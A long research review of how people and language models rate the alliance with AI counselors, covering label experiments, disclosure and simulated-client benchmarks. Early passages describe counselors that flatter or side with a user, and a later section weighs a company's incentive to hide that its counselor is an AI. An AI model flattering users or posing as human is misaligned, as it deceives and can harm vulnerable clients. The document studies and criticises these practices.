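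Outside tests of what a program will agree to can catch some of this. In 2025 Jared Moore and colleagues found that language models responded inappropriately to common therapy situations. Their test includes cases where a good reply avoids reinforcing a delusion or enabling suicidal thinking. Hull and colleagues generated 100 replies from Ash to each of ten such prompts, and 87.7 percent passed, within the range reported for human therapists. This is useful evidence about replies to a single alarming message, but it doesn't cover the more ordinary case of a counselor that sides with a user against his wife a little more each week, where no single reply would look dangerous.

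Some agreement is good practice, since a client who feels judged may stop talking, and none of the studies that link alliance to symptoms varied how readily the counselor agreed. So it isn't known how much of a typical alliance score comes from flattery, or whether users who are flattered more do worse.

### Scores that never dip

In human therapy, the alliance is expected to come under strain at times, and therapists call a serious strain a rupture. Some clients complain openly, as the man with the thought diary did. Others withdraw, giving short answers or politely agreeing to homework they don't intend to do. Withdrawal is harder to notice, and a client who hides annoyance in the session may hide it on the questionnaire too. To repair the rupture, the therapist has to notice it, invite the client to talk about it, as the man's therapist did, and admit any part in causing it. They may then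 change the task or explain it better.

A good course of therapy can therefore include a low alliance score. *Therapeutic alliance, motivation for change, and mental distress*, a study of webcam therapy for people with internet use disorders, notes that the alliance often follows a curve in short treatments. The patients who eventually improved most gave only moderate alliance ratings in the middle of treatment. Their ratings then rose more steeply than anyone else's, while their symptoms were still severe. Overall, patients' ratings did not predict their outcomes. Therapists' ratings did, but these are not available when the counselor is an AI.

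Average scores for AI counselors rarely show such a curve. Laura's average barely changed between the first week and the fourth, and in *Anna vs. Judith* the averages for both AI therapies were high in week 1 and slightly higher in week 4. This could mean that users had no strains to report, perhaps because the program never required anything difficult of them. An average can also stay flat while individual scores rise and fall. Suppose 100 people rate a counselor every week, and each week a different ten of them lower their score by a point and restore it the week after. The average is always 0.1 lower than it would otherwise be, so it looks steady, although by week 10 every user has had a strain and most have recovered from it.

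Researchers could report how many users' scores fell by more than measurement error could explain, and how many of those scores recovered. They could then read the conversations around each fall to see what the counselor said and whether it noticed the problem. The count would have to include people who stopped answering, because a user who takes offense and deletes the app never submits a low score.

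## How knowing the counselor is an AI changes ratings

Users of Woebot, Wysa and Clare knew they were dealing with a program, so their alliance scores can't show how that knowledge affected their ratings. To measure its effect, researchers show people the same message and vary only what they say about its source. They can also keep the stated source the same and vary whether a person or an AI wrote the message. An experiment that varies both can separate the effect of the words from the effect of people's beliefs about who wrote them.

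In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) had 1,454 people in the United States each read one medical question, imagine having asked it, and rate one answer for empathy from 1 to 5. The study used 65 of the Reddit questions from the 2023 comparison of ChatGPT with physicians. Either a physician or ChatGPT had written each answer, and a label, which could be true or false, attributed it to one or the other.

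| Who wrote the answer | Label: physician | Label: chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The chatbot label lowered the rating by 0.35 points for ChatGPT's answers and by 0.25 for the physicians', an average of 0.30. ChatGPT's answers scored about one point higher than the physicians' under either label. That gap was roughly three times the label's average effect, and ratings of trust and quality followed the same pattern. The highest-scoring answers were ChatGPT's when people wrongly believed a physician had written them.

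These figures are less certain because Ruben and colleagues counted only people who passed their checks, which included naming the supposed author correctly. That left 978 people with the physician label but only 476 with the chatbot label. If the groups started at about equal size, the chatbot groups lost far more people, and those who remained may differ from those who were lost.

### How much the label matters

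Other experiments with randomly assigned labels have mostly found effects in the same direction, usually modest ones. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024), 1,050 people rated identical medical advice labeled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. On average, they rated the advice about a quarter of a standard deviation more empathetic when it was labeled as human than when it was labeled as AI (Cohen's d = 0.27). The label made no difference to how easy they found the advice to understand. Advice credited to a human and an AI together was rated no higher than advice credited to the AI alone.

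Blake, Berman and Solomon (2026), in *Perceptions of Therapists Identified as AI Generated or Human*, used a test closer to therapy. They played 300 people two recordings with the same content, both made by a human therapist, and identified one of the therapists as AI-generated. Listeners rated the therapist they believed to be human as more empathic, found that therapist's treatment more credible, and expected it to work better. Because everyone heard both recordings, the difference in labels was hard to miss, and some listeners may have guessed the study's purpose.

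In two other projects, people judged replies to their own troubles. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, had participants describe an emotionally difficult situation and rate a reply written by either Bing Chat or a person. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, but the AI label reduced the effect. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies in which 6,282 people all received AI-written replies. Replies labeled as human seemed more empathic and supportive, and left people with more positive and fewer negative emotions. This effect held across reply lengths, delays and language models, and came mainly from replies that emphasized sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. The Hebrew University Psychology Department (2025), where some of the team work, adds that people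 also rated the human-labeled replies as more authentic.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) reports the weakest label effects. The study used advice to a friend facing a breakup, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4, and chose the texts that earlier readers had found most human. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no significant effect on any rating. In the second, with 500 people, every page repeated the label beside a small icon of a person or a robot, and the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality from 3.91 to 3.60 out of 5 and of emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08.

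Festor and colleagues reasonably conclude that the bias against AI is limited, but their first experiment doesn't show that it was absent. In all eight pairs of averages that differed only in whether the label named a human or an AI, the AI label had the lower average, by between 0.04 and 0.22 points. A small, real effect would look much like this, especially if many participants hardly noticed the label. The researchers had already removed 288 of the original 931 participants for failing to correctly recall what the instructions had told them about the author.

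Some of what researchers call bias may also be correct reasoning. The emotional empathy item asked whether the author seemed to experience emotions or situations similar to the friend's. A reader who learns that the author is a language model has good reason to lower that rating. The rating fell by only a third of a point, which is more surprising than the fall itself.

### Guessing the author

Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, reported a much larger gap, but they didn't tell readers who wrote each reply. Thirteen experts, most of them clinical psychologists, replied to 18 short scenes from couple therapy. ChatGPT replied to the same scenes, instructed to do well on the qualities that readers would rate. Colleagues voted for the best of the experts' replies and the best of ChatGPT's. Then 830 people read one reply per scene, rated it on five statements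 for a total between 5 and 35, and guessed who had written it.

Readers were little better than chance at guessing who wrote each reply. They recognized the therapists' replies 56.1 percent of the time and ChatGPT's 51.2 percent. ChatGPT's replies received an average rating of 27.7, compared with 26.1 for the therapists' replies. Replies that readers attributed to a therapist averaged 29.5, compared with 23.8 for those they attributed to ChatGPT.

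Hatch and colleagues call this an attribution bias and suggest that it reflects a dislike of ChatGPT acting as a therapist. But some readers may have decided that a machine wrote a reply because they found it cold or generic. The size of the gap suggests that this happened often. The gap covers 19 percent of the scale's range, while the assigned labels in the experiment by Ruben and colleagues moved empathy ratings by less than 8 percent of their scale's range.

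### When the labels are honest

The most useful comparison is between AI and human texts that both carry their true labels, because an AI counselor that identifies itself competes with human counselors who do the same. The results of such comparisons differ. In the Reddit experiment, ChatGPT's answers were still rated higher than the physicians' (3.30 to 2.58). *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that, in the study by Yin and colleagues, people felt equally heard by the AI and by a human when the labels were accurate.

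*AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain had 84 graduate students of clinical psychology rate three excerpts from real therapy sessions and three written by a customized ChatGPT. Without labels, the students rated the AI excerpts higher for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness. They again rated the AI excerpts higher when the labels were swapped and those excerpts were presented as human. When the researchers revealed the true sources, the students rated the human excerpts higher on all three measures.

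Differences in the material probably explain much of the disagreement. Physicians answering strangers on Reddit wrote short replies that trained coders found rushed, so ChatGPT started with a large lead. Pareek and Jain matched their excerpts for length, topic and complexity, which left the AI a smaller lead. Their students were also training for a job that AI might take over. The students saw the true labels just after the researchers had given them false ones, so some of the final change in their ratings may be a reaction to having been fooled.

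### Expressions of feeling from a chatbot

If the label lowers ratings because people doubt that a program can care, it should lower them most when the program claims to have a feeling. *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots* (Seitz, 2024) tested this. In the first of three experiments, 355 people imagined having a chest pain that spread to their arms and described it to a scripted chatbot, which asked questions and listed possible causes. Everyone knew it was a chatbot. Three versions added three or four messages to the same script. One claimed to feel with the person ("I can well understand your concerns"), one expressed sympathy ("I am sorry to hear that"), and one offered help ("I will give my best to help you"). A fourth version added nothing.

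All three kinds of message made the chatbot seem warmer than the plain version, but they also made it seem less authentic. People rated its authenticity on five items about whether it faked its identity or changed its behavior to please them. The second experiment, with 345 people, gave the chatbot a name, Jan, and a photograph of a male physician. In the third, 361 people watched a video of a text chat between a patient and a human physician who sent almost the same messages.

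| Added messages | Plain chatbot | Chatbot with name and photo | Human physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.45 | 4.97 | 5.08 |
| Feeling with the patient | 4.42 | 4.19 | 5.20 |
| Sympathy | 4.55 | 4.22 | 4.96 |
| Offers of help | 4.90 | 4.82 | 5.02 |

*Average perceived authenticity; higher means more authentic.*

Claims of feeling lowered the chatbot's authenticity rating by about one point in the first experiment and about three-quarters of a point in the second. The same claims did not significantly lower the physician's rating. Offers of help lowered the plain chatbot's rating by about half a point but barely lowered the rating of the chatbot with a name and photo.

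Seitz then estimated how these impressions affected people's willingness to use the chatbot, first through trust and then through intention. For the version that claimed to feel with the user, in the first experiment, the two routes were:

- through warmth: 0.68 × 0.36 × 0.87 ≈ +0.21
- through authenticity: −1.02 × 0.28 × 0.87 ≈ −0.25

The first number in each line is how much the messages changed the impression of warmth or authenticity, the second is how strongly that impression was associated with trust, and the third is how strongly trust was associated with intention to use. The two routes nearly cancel, and people were no more willing to use one of the four chatbots than another. A developer who tested only warmth would have thought the sympathetic messages were a success. Seitz randomly assigned only the messages, so the evidence linking warmth and authenticity to trust is correlational.

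The table also makes the contrast with the human physician look cleaner than it is. People in the first two experiments took part in a conversation by typing and clicking, while those in the third watched a video of someone else's for about seven minutes. Seitz also excluded 61 viewers who thought the video showed a chatbot, and they may have been the ones who found the physician's sympathy mechanical. A single experiment that presented the same live chat as AI to some participants and as human to others would give a cleaner comparison.

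### Bystanders and clients

Most of these participants read or listened to something intended for someone else, and most judged a single reply. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites a systematic review of 15 studies comparing AI and human empathy, which found that most relied on text, many used stand-ins for patients, and few used validated measures. Hatch's questionnaire has an item for the alliance, but it covers only whether the reply shows understanding of the speaker and omits goals and tasks.

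Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, studied something closer to a relationship. In a 15-minute text exchange, 492 German university students took turns answering personal questions with a supposed partner. The partner's answers had been written beforehand, either by other students or by PaLM 2, an older Google model that invented six student characters. In the more personal exchanges, labeling the partner an AI lowered closeness ratings from 4.17 to 3.72, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Students who thought their partner was an AI still felt about a point closer to it afterward than before.

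Students also wrote less to a partner they thought was an AI, about 182 words compared with 198 for one they thought was human, and students who wrote more tended to feel closer. If clients also write less to a counselor they know is an AI, the label could weaken the relationship, since Gelso counts how much the client reveals as part of the real relationship. But the partner's answers never responded to anything the student had written, and the researchers had screened out people with mental health problems. The AI characters also created closeness partly by disclosing more about lives they didn't have, which an honest AI counselor can't do.

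One study involved real clients, and their counselors were human. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, examined 75,777 WhatsApp conversations with a crisis helpline in India, whose rules forbid counselors to use AI in chats. Using a language model, they found 1,157 conversations in which the client suspected that the counselor was an AI. The share of conversations with such suspicions rose from 0.8 percent in June 2024 to 2.6 percent in March 2025. Suspicion often followed an unanswered question, a repeated phrase or an impersonal reply. Of these clients, 250 said they wanted a human, two said they wanted an AI, and most gave no clear preference.

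When clients suspected they were talking to a bot, most counselors replied that they were human. About 55 percent of the clients they reassured became less suspicious, and another 28 percent dropped the subject. When counselors steered the conversation back to the client's problem instead, about half of the clients kept pressing, grew frustrated or left. Shah and colleagues conclude that reassurance works markedly better. It probably helps, but counselors chose how to respond, and those who answered directly may have been better counselors in other ways. Some clients may also have become suspicious because the helpline's opening messages were automated.

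### Why app users can still report a strong alliance

People who know that their counselor is a program give it alliance scores close to those of human therapists. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a test of a GPT-4 chatbot in which users rated its empathy at about 8.7 out of 10. These results can be consistent with the labeling experiments, because app surveys have no comparison group that believes the program is human. Clare's average of 3.76 might have been higher if users had been told it was human. If the AI label lowered scores by a quarter of a standard deviation, as it did for the German students, the average without that loss would have been about 3.9.

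App users have also chosen to talk to an AI. In four experiments led by Joshua Wenger, people could choose either a human or ChatGPT to respond to them with empathy, and they chose the human 57 to 62 percent of the time, according to *The AI empathy paradox* on Michael Inzlicht's website. Yet they rated the AI's responses higher, according to the title of the paper, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. A labeling experiment assigns an AI to everyone, including the majority who would have turned it down, whereas an app survey reaches mostly the minority who would have chosen it.

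Experience with an AI may also change how people rate it, and the labeling experiments mostly capture a first reaction. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people talked with a chatbot for five days and, for comparison, also kept a journal. They rated the technology's empathy at 67.8 after the conversations and 51.6 after journaling (d = 0.74), but their trust in it did not change.

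### How the genuineness gap fares

Herbener and Damholdt's genuineness gap predicts that warm words will count for less when people know a machine produced them. Nearly all the experiments support this, and the loss occurs roughly where the theory predicts. Rubin's team traced it mainly to replies about sharing feelings and caring, and Seitz's chatbot lost the most authenticity when it claimed to have feelings.

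Doubt about an AI's sincerity explains two results less well. People who saw the AI label on medical advice rated the advice as less reliable (d = 0.28), a drop about as large as the one for empathy, and Blake's listeners expected less from the treatment itself. A general distrust of AI would produce both results even if people did not doubt its sincerity. Herbener and Damholdt also expect a humanlike appearance to narrow the gap, but Jan's name and photograph made the chatbot seem warmer overall and less authentic (4.54, compared with 4.82 without them). They also did not significantly reduce the drop in ratings when the chatbot claimed to have feelings.

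In Seitz's three experiments, the plain chatbot that expressed no feeling received the highest authenticity score. It scored above the human physician, although the two were rated in different experiments. This supports the view of the Replika users who valued their companion as a machine, and it suggests that people judge a chatbot's authenticity by whether it behaves like a machine.

None of the experiments tested the theory's main claim, which is about how people see themselves after a course of therapy. Rubin's finding that replies labeled as human left people in a better mood comes closest, but it concerns mood after one message rather than self-worth.

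### Whether to tell clients

These results give a company a reason to hide the fact that its counselor is an AI. A false human label would probably raise ratings a little, and in some experiments it produced the highest scores. But those scores came from people who were wrong about whom they were talking to, so in Gelso's terms they combine high perceived genuineness with very low realism. Kleinert and colleagues say that ethics requires revealing the source in clinical use. Quartz reports that in 2025 the American Psychological Association asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate chatbots marketed as therapists.

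Concealment is also hard to keep up. Clients of the Indian helpline asked directly whether their counselor was human, often early in the conversation, and most calmed down when truthfully told yes. A concealed AI would have to lie or change the subject, and changing the subject worked badly. Concealment could also harm human counselors. Rubin and colleagues found that people who suspected, without any prompting, that AI had helped with a human-labeled message thought it less empathic. If hidden AI became common, more clients would have reason for that suspicion.

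Disclosing AI use can lower ratings even when a human remains in charge. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician's empathy at 4.00 when AI wasn't mentioned and 3.80 when the physician was described as using it only for administrative work. Together with the finding that "human and AI" advice did no better than AI advice, this means that therapists who admit to a small amount of AI help may lower their ratings nearly as much as those who admit to a lot. That gives therapists a reason not to disclose their use of AI, so clients have reason to wonder whether they are being told.

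Telling users once, at the start, that the counselor is an AI may not be enough for them to remember it. In Festor's first experiment, almost a third of participants couldn't correctly recall what they had been told about the author, even though they were reminded during a task that typically took nine minutes. Repeating the label with an icon on every page cut that share to about a sixth. A distressed person using a counseling app may need at least as many reminders.

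Developers can reduce the loss of perceived authenticity by having the counselor offer help instead of claiming feelings. In Seitz's first experiment, participants rated the chatbot that offered help almost as warm as the two that claimed feelings (4.78, compared with 4.91 and 4.94) and 0.35 to 0.48 points more authentic.

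## Ratings by simulated clients and language models

Participants in the labeling experiments and users of Woebot, Clare and Therabot gave their own ratings. Collecting such ratings can take weeks, during which a company may change its AI counselor several times. Some research teams now have language models fill in the questionnaires instead.

A developer could use a language model to score Maya's counselor in two ways. A simulated client is a model that is given a description of Maya, talks to the counselor as her, and then completes the WAI-SR in character. A model rater is instead given the transcript of a finished conversation and fills in the questionnaire based on what it has read.

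A simulated client helps to create the conversation it scores, whereas a language model that rates a real client's conversation may misjudge it but can't change it. If a simulated Maya happily does every breathing exercise, the counselor never has to respond to the real Maya's wish to talk about resigning. The conversation goes better than it would have with the real Maya, and the score rises.

### ClientCAST

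*Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) presents ClientCAST, an early system for testing AI therapists on simulated clients. A language model reads the transcript of a real counseling session and writes a profile of the client, including the problem, the reason for seeking counseling and which of 61 symptoms the client shows. The model also rates the client's personality, mood swings, reluctance to express emotion and resistance to the therapist. One profile describes Ricky, an actor in his late twenties who uses methamphetamine.

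A model then receives the profile and the original transcript, with instructions to talk as that client would in a new session with a different therapist. Afterward it answers five questionnaires, including the SRS and the WAI-SR. Its only record of the session is the prompt, which contains the conversation, the client's problem and the client's personality. Its task is therefore much like a model rater's, except that it is instructed to answer as the client.

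To check the questionnaires, the researchers used transcripts of 300 sessions between human therapists and human clients, taken from YouTube and Vimeo videos. By the standards of motivational interviewing, 213 were of high quality and 87 of low quality. For each session, a model took on the client's profile, read the transcript and answered the questionnaires as that client. Scores for the alliance and the outcome clearly separated the high-quality sessions from the low-quality ones, especially when the model was Claude 3 or Llama 3 70B. Scores for how positive or stirred up the client felt did not clearly separate them.

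So a language model can recognize poor counseling from a transcript. The researchers could not check whether it answers as the client would have, because they had no ratings from the real clients. The quality labels reflect the therapist's technique, and a client can dislike a technically good session. Developers would also want to compare current AI counselors, which probably differ from each other much less than the good and poor sessions did.

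The researchers also extracted a new profile from each simulated session and compared it with the original. Llama 3 70B reproduced 86 percent of the symptoms and 78 percent of the traits, while GPT-3.5 reproduced 84 and 59 percent. Resistance to the therapist, one of the most important traits for an alliance, was among the less stable. When clients drifted from their profiles, those played by GPT-3.5 tended to become more resilient and those played by Claude 3 and Llama 3 more sensitive, so a therapist's score could depend on which model plays the client.

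Simulated clients gave four AI therapists alliance scores comparable to those for human therapists in recorded sessions. But the human therapists worked with real clients, who may have been harder to please.

### PsychEval

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PsychEval*, used a language model as the rater and held no live sessions. They collected 369 case reports from Chinese psychology journals and had GPT-5 rewrite each one as the dialogue of a course of therapy, averaging 7.6 sessions. They intend the dialogues for training and testing AI counselors.

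To show that the dialogues were good, they had a language model act as a supervisor and score them alongside nine other collections. One was *CACTUS*, more than 31,000 CBT conversations that Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) generated with GPT-4o. The supervisor model rated the relationship from the client's side, using the Real Relationship Inventory for genuineness and realism and the SRS for the alliance. It also estimated the client's symptoms.

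| Collection of dialogues | Real relationship | SRS | Symptoms (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsychEval | 6.70 | 8.29 | 1.48 |
| PsyDTCorpus | 6.94 | 8.01 | 3.06 |
| SimPsyDial | 6.11 | 7.63 | 2.97 |
| CACTUS | 6.37 | 7.47 | 3.09 |
| PsyDial | 6.36 | 6.99 | 3.23 |
| CPsyCoun | 6.15 | 6.83 | 2.94 |
| SMILE | 6.52 | 6.80 | 3.04 |
| ESConv | 6.49 | 6.36 | 3.07 |
| Psy-Insight (Chinese) | 6.09 | 5.38 | 2.82 |
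| Psy-Insight (English) | 4.98 | 4.91 | 2.75 |

PsychEval leads PsyDTCorpus by 0.28 points on the SRS and trails it by 0.24 on the real-relationship scale. The gaps are nearly the same size, so the deficit deserves as much weight as the lead. Pan and colleagues discuss only the lead, and the table includes no spread for either score. On an observer's version of the real-relationship scale, PsychEval came first, with 7.64 against 7.44, so the ratings can't establish which dialogues contain the more genuine relationship.

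The scores seem to be averages out of 10. If so, PsychEval's 8.29 equals about 33 out of 40 on the usual SRS, below the cut-off of 36.

The comparison also favors PsychEval because it follows clients to the end of therapy, while most of the other collections consist of single sessions, in which clients are usually still explaining their problems. GPT-5 wrote the PsychEval sessions from reports of how the treatment had gone, so low symptoms and a comfortable relationship in the last sessions were part of the story. Scoring only the first session of each case would have been fairer.

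In PsychEval, GPT-5 wrote both sides of each conversation, and a model given a separate prompt judged the result, so 8.29 is a rating of written dialogue. Pan and colleagues write that the clients "report" the highest satisfaction and alliance, but no client, real or simulated, gave a rating. The case reports also describe human counselors. The scores therefore can't show whether a person who knows that the counselor is a program would find it genuine.

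### CARE-Bench and Ψ-Arena

*CARE-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests AI counselors in conversation with simulated clients. The team drew 500 client profiles from more than 1,500 published Chinese cases and tried to make the simulated clients behave less smoothly. Ten psychologists talked with the clients and noted where each one behaved unlike a real person. The team turned these notes into rules, about five per client. Under one rule, a suspicious, anxious client refutes the counselor's suggestions at first and shows helplessness only later. Before each client reply, the system turns the rules into yes-or-no questions, uses them to check its draft and rewrites the draft if it breaks a rule.

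The rules made a modest difference. Two psychology professionals talked with 50 of the clients, with and without the rules, and rated them on seven-point scales. Authenticity rose from 5.85 to 6.25 with the rules. The rating for how much the client challenged the counselor rose from 3.83 to 4.08 but was still the lowest of the six ratings.

GPT-4o, not the simulated client, reads each transcript and fills in the WAI, Barrett-Lennard's empathy scale and a scale of counseling skills. Average alliance scores ranged from 3.26 out of 5 for MeChat, a Chinese counseling model, to 3.96 for DeepSeek-R1. The averages for Therabot and Clare were similar, but those came from users' ratings. The benchmark omits Barrett-Lennard's congruence scale, so it has no score for genuineness.

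Two psychologists scored 100 of the dialogues, and the average consistency between them and GPT-4o was 0.72. GPT-4o's average alliance score was almost the same as theirs (3.58 versus 3.60), but it rated the bond higher (3.87 versus 3.69) and agreement on tasks lower (3.34 versus 3.47). Like GPT-4o, the psychologists read transcripts, so the comparison shows that GPT-4o agrees fairly well with trained observers, who often disagree with clients.

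CARE-Bench's simulated clients vary in personality, and the AI counselors did worse with those who were low in openness, conscientiousness or agreeableness, or high in neuroticism. Psychologists who read the weakest sessions found that the counselors pressed tasks on discouraged clients too early and kept telling distressed clients to calm down. A counselor's average alliance score therefore depends partly on how many clients with these traits the benchmark includes.

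In *Ψ-ARENA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o plays the client for 25 rounds and then scores the session as the client, as a supervisor and as the counselor. As the client, it is instructed to open up and share feelings early on, reveal deeper causes in the middle, and look for solutions and perhaps express hope at the end. The questionnaire it completes as the client covers trust, and a high rating may partly reflect these instructions, since the client would have behaved trustingly with almost any counselor.

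Two graduate students in psychology ranked 30 dialogues from four AI counselors, and their rankings largely agreed with GPT-4o's, most closely on the client's scale. The researchers compared rankings because human scores had fluctuated too much in a pilot. That was sensible, but agreement on rankings doesn't show how closely GPT-4o's scores match human scores.

### Predicting what real clients said

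CARE, which is unrelated to CARE-Bench, provides the missing comparison with clients' own ratings. Li and colleagues had clients' alliance ratings for 793 text counseling sessions and trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict them from the transcripts. For each answer, GPT-4o drafted an explanation of why the client might have given that score, and a counseling expert corrected the draft. They tested the model on clients whose sessions it had not seen in training.

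| Who or what estimated the client's rating | Goal | Task | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's own counselor | .30 | .30 | .22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | .24 | .36 | .26 |
| GPT-4o | .43 | .48 | .37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | .42 | .49 | .40 |
| CARE | .52 | .50 | .46 |

*Correlation with the client's own rating.*

A model with only the transcript can therefore estimate a client's view better than the counselor in the conversation can. Still, a correlation of .52 accounts for only about 27 percent of the variance in clients' ratings.

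The errors are less encouraging. Li and colleagues report the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. CARE's was 1.00 for goal, 1.05 for task and 0.70 for bond. Guessing the average rating every time would give errors of about 1.04, 1.12 and 0.86, so CARE is clearly better only on bond. GPT-4o's errors of 2.03, 1.62 and 0.97 are worse than that guess on all three.

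GPT-4o can therefore identify, to some extent, which sessions clients liked better, but it estimates poorly how much they liked them. Benchmarks like CARE-Bench rely on untrained model raters, so their rankings of counselors may be informative even if an average of 3.6 is not, and comparing that average with scores from human therapy would be a mistake.

CARE also misses some quiet strains in the alliance, which therapists find hard to notice as well. It predicted a high rating for mutual respect from a client who arrived late and left early but was polite throughout. When another client praised earlier sessions and then withdrew into minimal replies, it gave too much weight to the praise. The published correlations pool sessions from many clients, so they don't show whether CARE would detect a fall in one client's opinion of a counselor.

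All the counselors were human. Users of an AI counselor may judge it by other things, such as whether it remembers them, and nobody has shown that CARE would predict their ratings equally well.

### Clients who agree too easily

Simulated clients tend to be too cooperative. In 2024, Lee and colleagues observed that AI clients diagnosed themselves. One said of a negative thought, "It might be labeling," using the CBT term for reducing oneself to a harsh label. Real clients usually tell a story about what happened instead. The AI clients were also consistently positive, with replies such as "I am willing to try it."

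Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling*, described four ways simulated clients departed from their profiles. The clients agreed to change for reasons that weren't theirs, abandoned beliefs that should have held them back, accepted plans they should have refused, and were more open to advice than their profiles allowed. Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *PATIENTACT*, wrote that simulated clients often resolve their main problem in a single session. One client in their comparison had explained her fear of criticism by the fourth turn and was proposing her own solutions by the middle of the session.

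The likely cause is the training that makes language models polite and helpful. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compliance* that telling such a model to be difficult makes it only superficially difficult.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*, show that this can badly distort a test. They built three AI counselors to help people quit smoking and instructed one of them to persuade and confront clients, contrary to motivational interviewing. Each counselor talked to 83 ordinary simulated clients and to 83 stricter ones with the same profiles. The stricter clients revealed their motives only when the counselor asked in the right way, and they ended the session if the counselor pushed too soon. A session succeeded if the client committed to a next step.

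| Counselor | Success with ordinary simulated clients | Success with stricter clients |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad | 89% | 0% |
| Standard motivational interviewing | 94% | 23% |
| Adapted to the stages of the test | 100% | 99% |

With ordinary simulated clients, the bad counselor looked nearly as successful as the standard one, and an alliance score from such clients might also fail to show the difference. The stricter clients have their own bias. Their rules come from motivational interviewing, and the adapted counselor received some of the same signals that controlled the client, so its 99 percent result is weak evidence of how it would do with real smokers.

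Even with ordinary clients, a model rater that scored the transcripts for quality gave the bad counselor 2.19 out of 5, against 4.70 for the standard one. The conversations contained evidence of poor counseling that the clients' behavior didn't reflect, so combining both methods may catch more than either would alone.

Simulated clients also invent details. In conversations with the same standard counselor, ordinary simulated clients stated facts missing from their profiles in 55 percent of their turns, and the stricter ones did so in 47 percent. Human clients did so in 7 percent of theirs, measured against profiles drawn from their own conversations.

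### Attempts to make clients more difficult

Liu and colleagues retrained a model to simulate clients, using 1,849 counseling conversations in which DeepSeek-V3.2 had rewritten some of the clients' replies to make them evasive, defensive or hostile. Experts found it more convincing than earlier simulators. Its examples of resistance still came mostly from DeepSeek-V3.2, though counselors helped define what might provoke resistance and checked the labels.

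Sabour and colleagues gave each simulated client a trust level from 1 to 4. It starts at 2.5 and rises or falls by 0.25 or 0.5 after an exchange, depending on how the therapist behaved. The client will mention trouble sleeping early on but holds back a painful childhood memory until trust is high enough. Human raters with a background in psychology gave these clients 4.15 out of 5 for realistic behavior, compared with 3.52 for the best of three older systems.

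GPT-5.4's ratings of the same conversations correlated only weakly with the human ratings, at .09 to .37 depending on the quality. When the researchers removed the step that works out the client's emotional reaction, people found the clients less realistic on all five qualities, while GPT-5.4 rated them more realistic on all five. A team that relied on GPT-5.4 would have tested counselors with the simulator that people found less realistic.

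A simulated client can match its profile and still seem unrealistic. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), simulated patients matched their assigned name, age and smoking status perfectly. Human participants rated them above the midpoint for realism, and one said a patient resembled a client of theirs, but another said the dialogue sounded "like a dramatic Disney movie". Participants in *Artificial Intelligence as a Training Tool in Clinical Psychology* (2026), who practiced counseling on an AI client, said it gave generic replies and opened up faster than a person would. One felt no therapeutic relationship had formed.

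### The case for simulated clients

One advantage of simulated clients over volunteers is safety. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) points out that researchers can't safely probe real crises with real people. An untested counselor might give a suicidal user a harmful response, and a developer should find that out before any suicidal person uses it. Medical schools have long used actors as patients, but Wang, Xiao and colleagues note that actors are expensive and that imitating distress for long periods can make them feel unwell.

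Researchers can also use simulated clients to give every counselor the same test. Two groups of real users always differ somewhat, and a person who has discussed a problem with one counselor can't bring it fresh to another. A simulated client can start again with the same profile and no memory of the last session. Its replies will vary, but researchers can run it many times and average the results. Ψ-Arena tested each of eight models with 100 simulated clients. A company could repeat such a test whenever it replaced the model behind its counselor.

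Volunteers can also practice on simulated clients. Sim, Lee and Choo (2025), in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?*, had 12 trained peer supporters chat with a simulated distressed client and then showed the sessions to six mental health professionals. Both groups thought the system could improve training. The professionals noticed that the supporters had missed signs of distress and given advice too early, which the supporters had not recognized as problems. The simulated client was good enough to bring out these mistakes, even if its ratings of the supporters would have been of little use.

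Skills practiced on simulated patients can also carry over to real people, as they did for Google's psychiatric intake model. The carryover was least clear for building a relationship, the skill that matters most here.

### What a simulated client can perceive

A simulated client's answer about genuineness is more useful as a prediction of what a person like the one in its profile would say than as a report of the model's own feelings. Researchers can test that prediction, but these studies don't show that a language model feels close to a counselor when it gives a high bond score.

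ClientCAST's profiles describe the client's problems, symptoms and personality, but not what the client believes about the counselor. A simulated client may therefore rate an AI counselor as though it were a human therapist. Since people tend to give lower ratings when they are told a counselor is an AI, simulated scores for genuineness could easily be too high.

The questionnaire can also reward an AI counselor for describing feelings it doesn't have. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) gives a language model 17 statements under the heading "working alliance". They include claims that the therapist shared its feelings and let the client know when it was happy or sad, and none is about agreement on goals or tasks. A model can answer the items about feelings accurately by finding the relevant words in the transcript.

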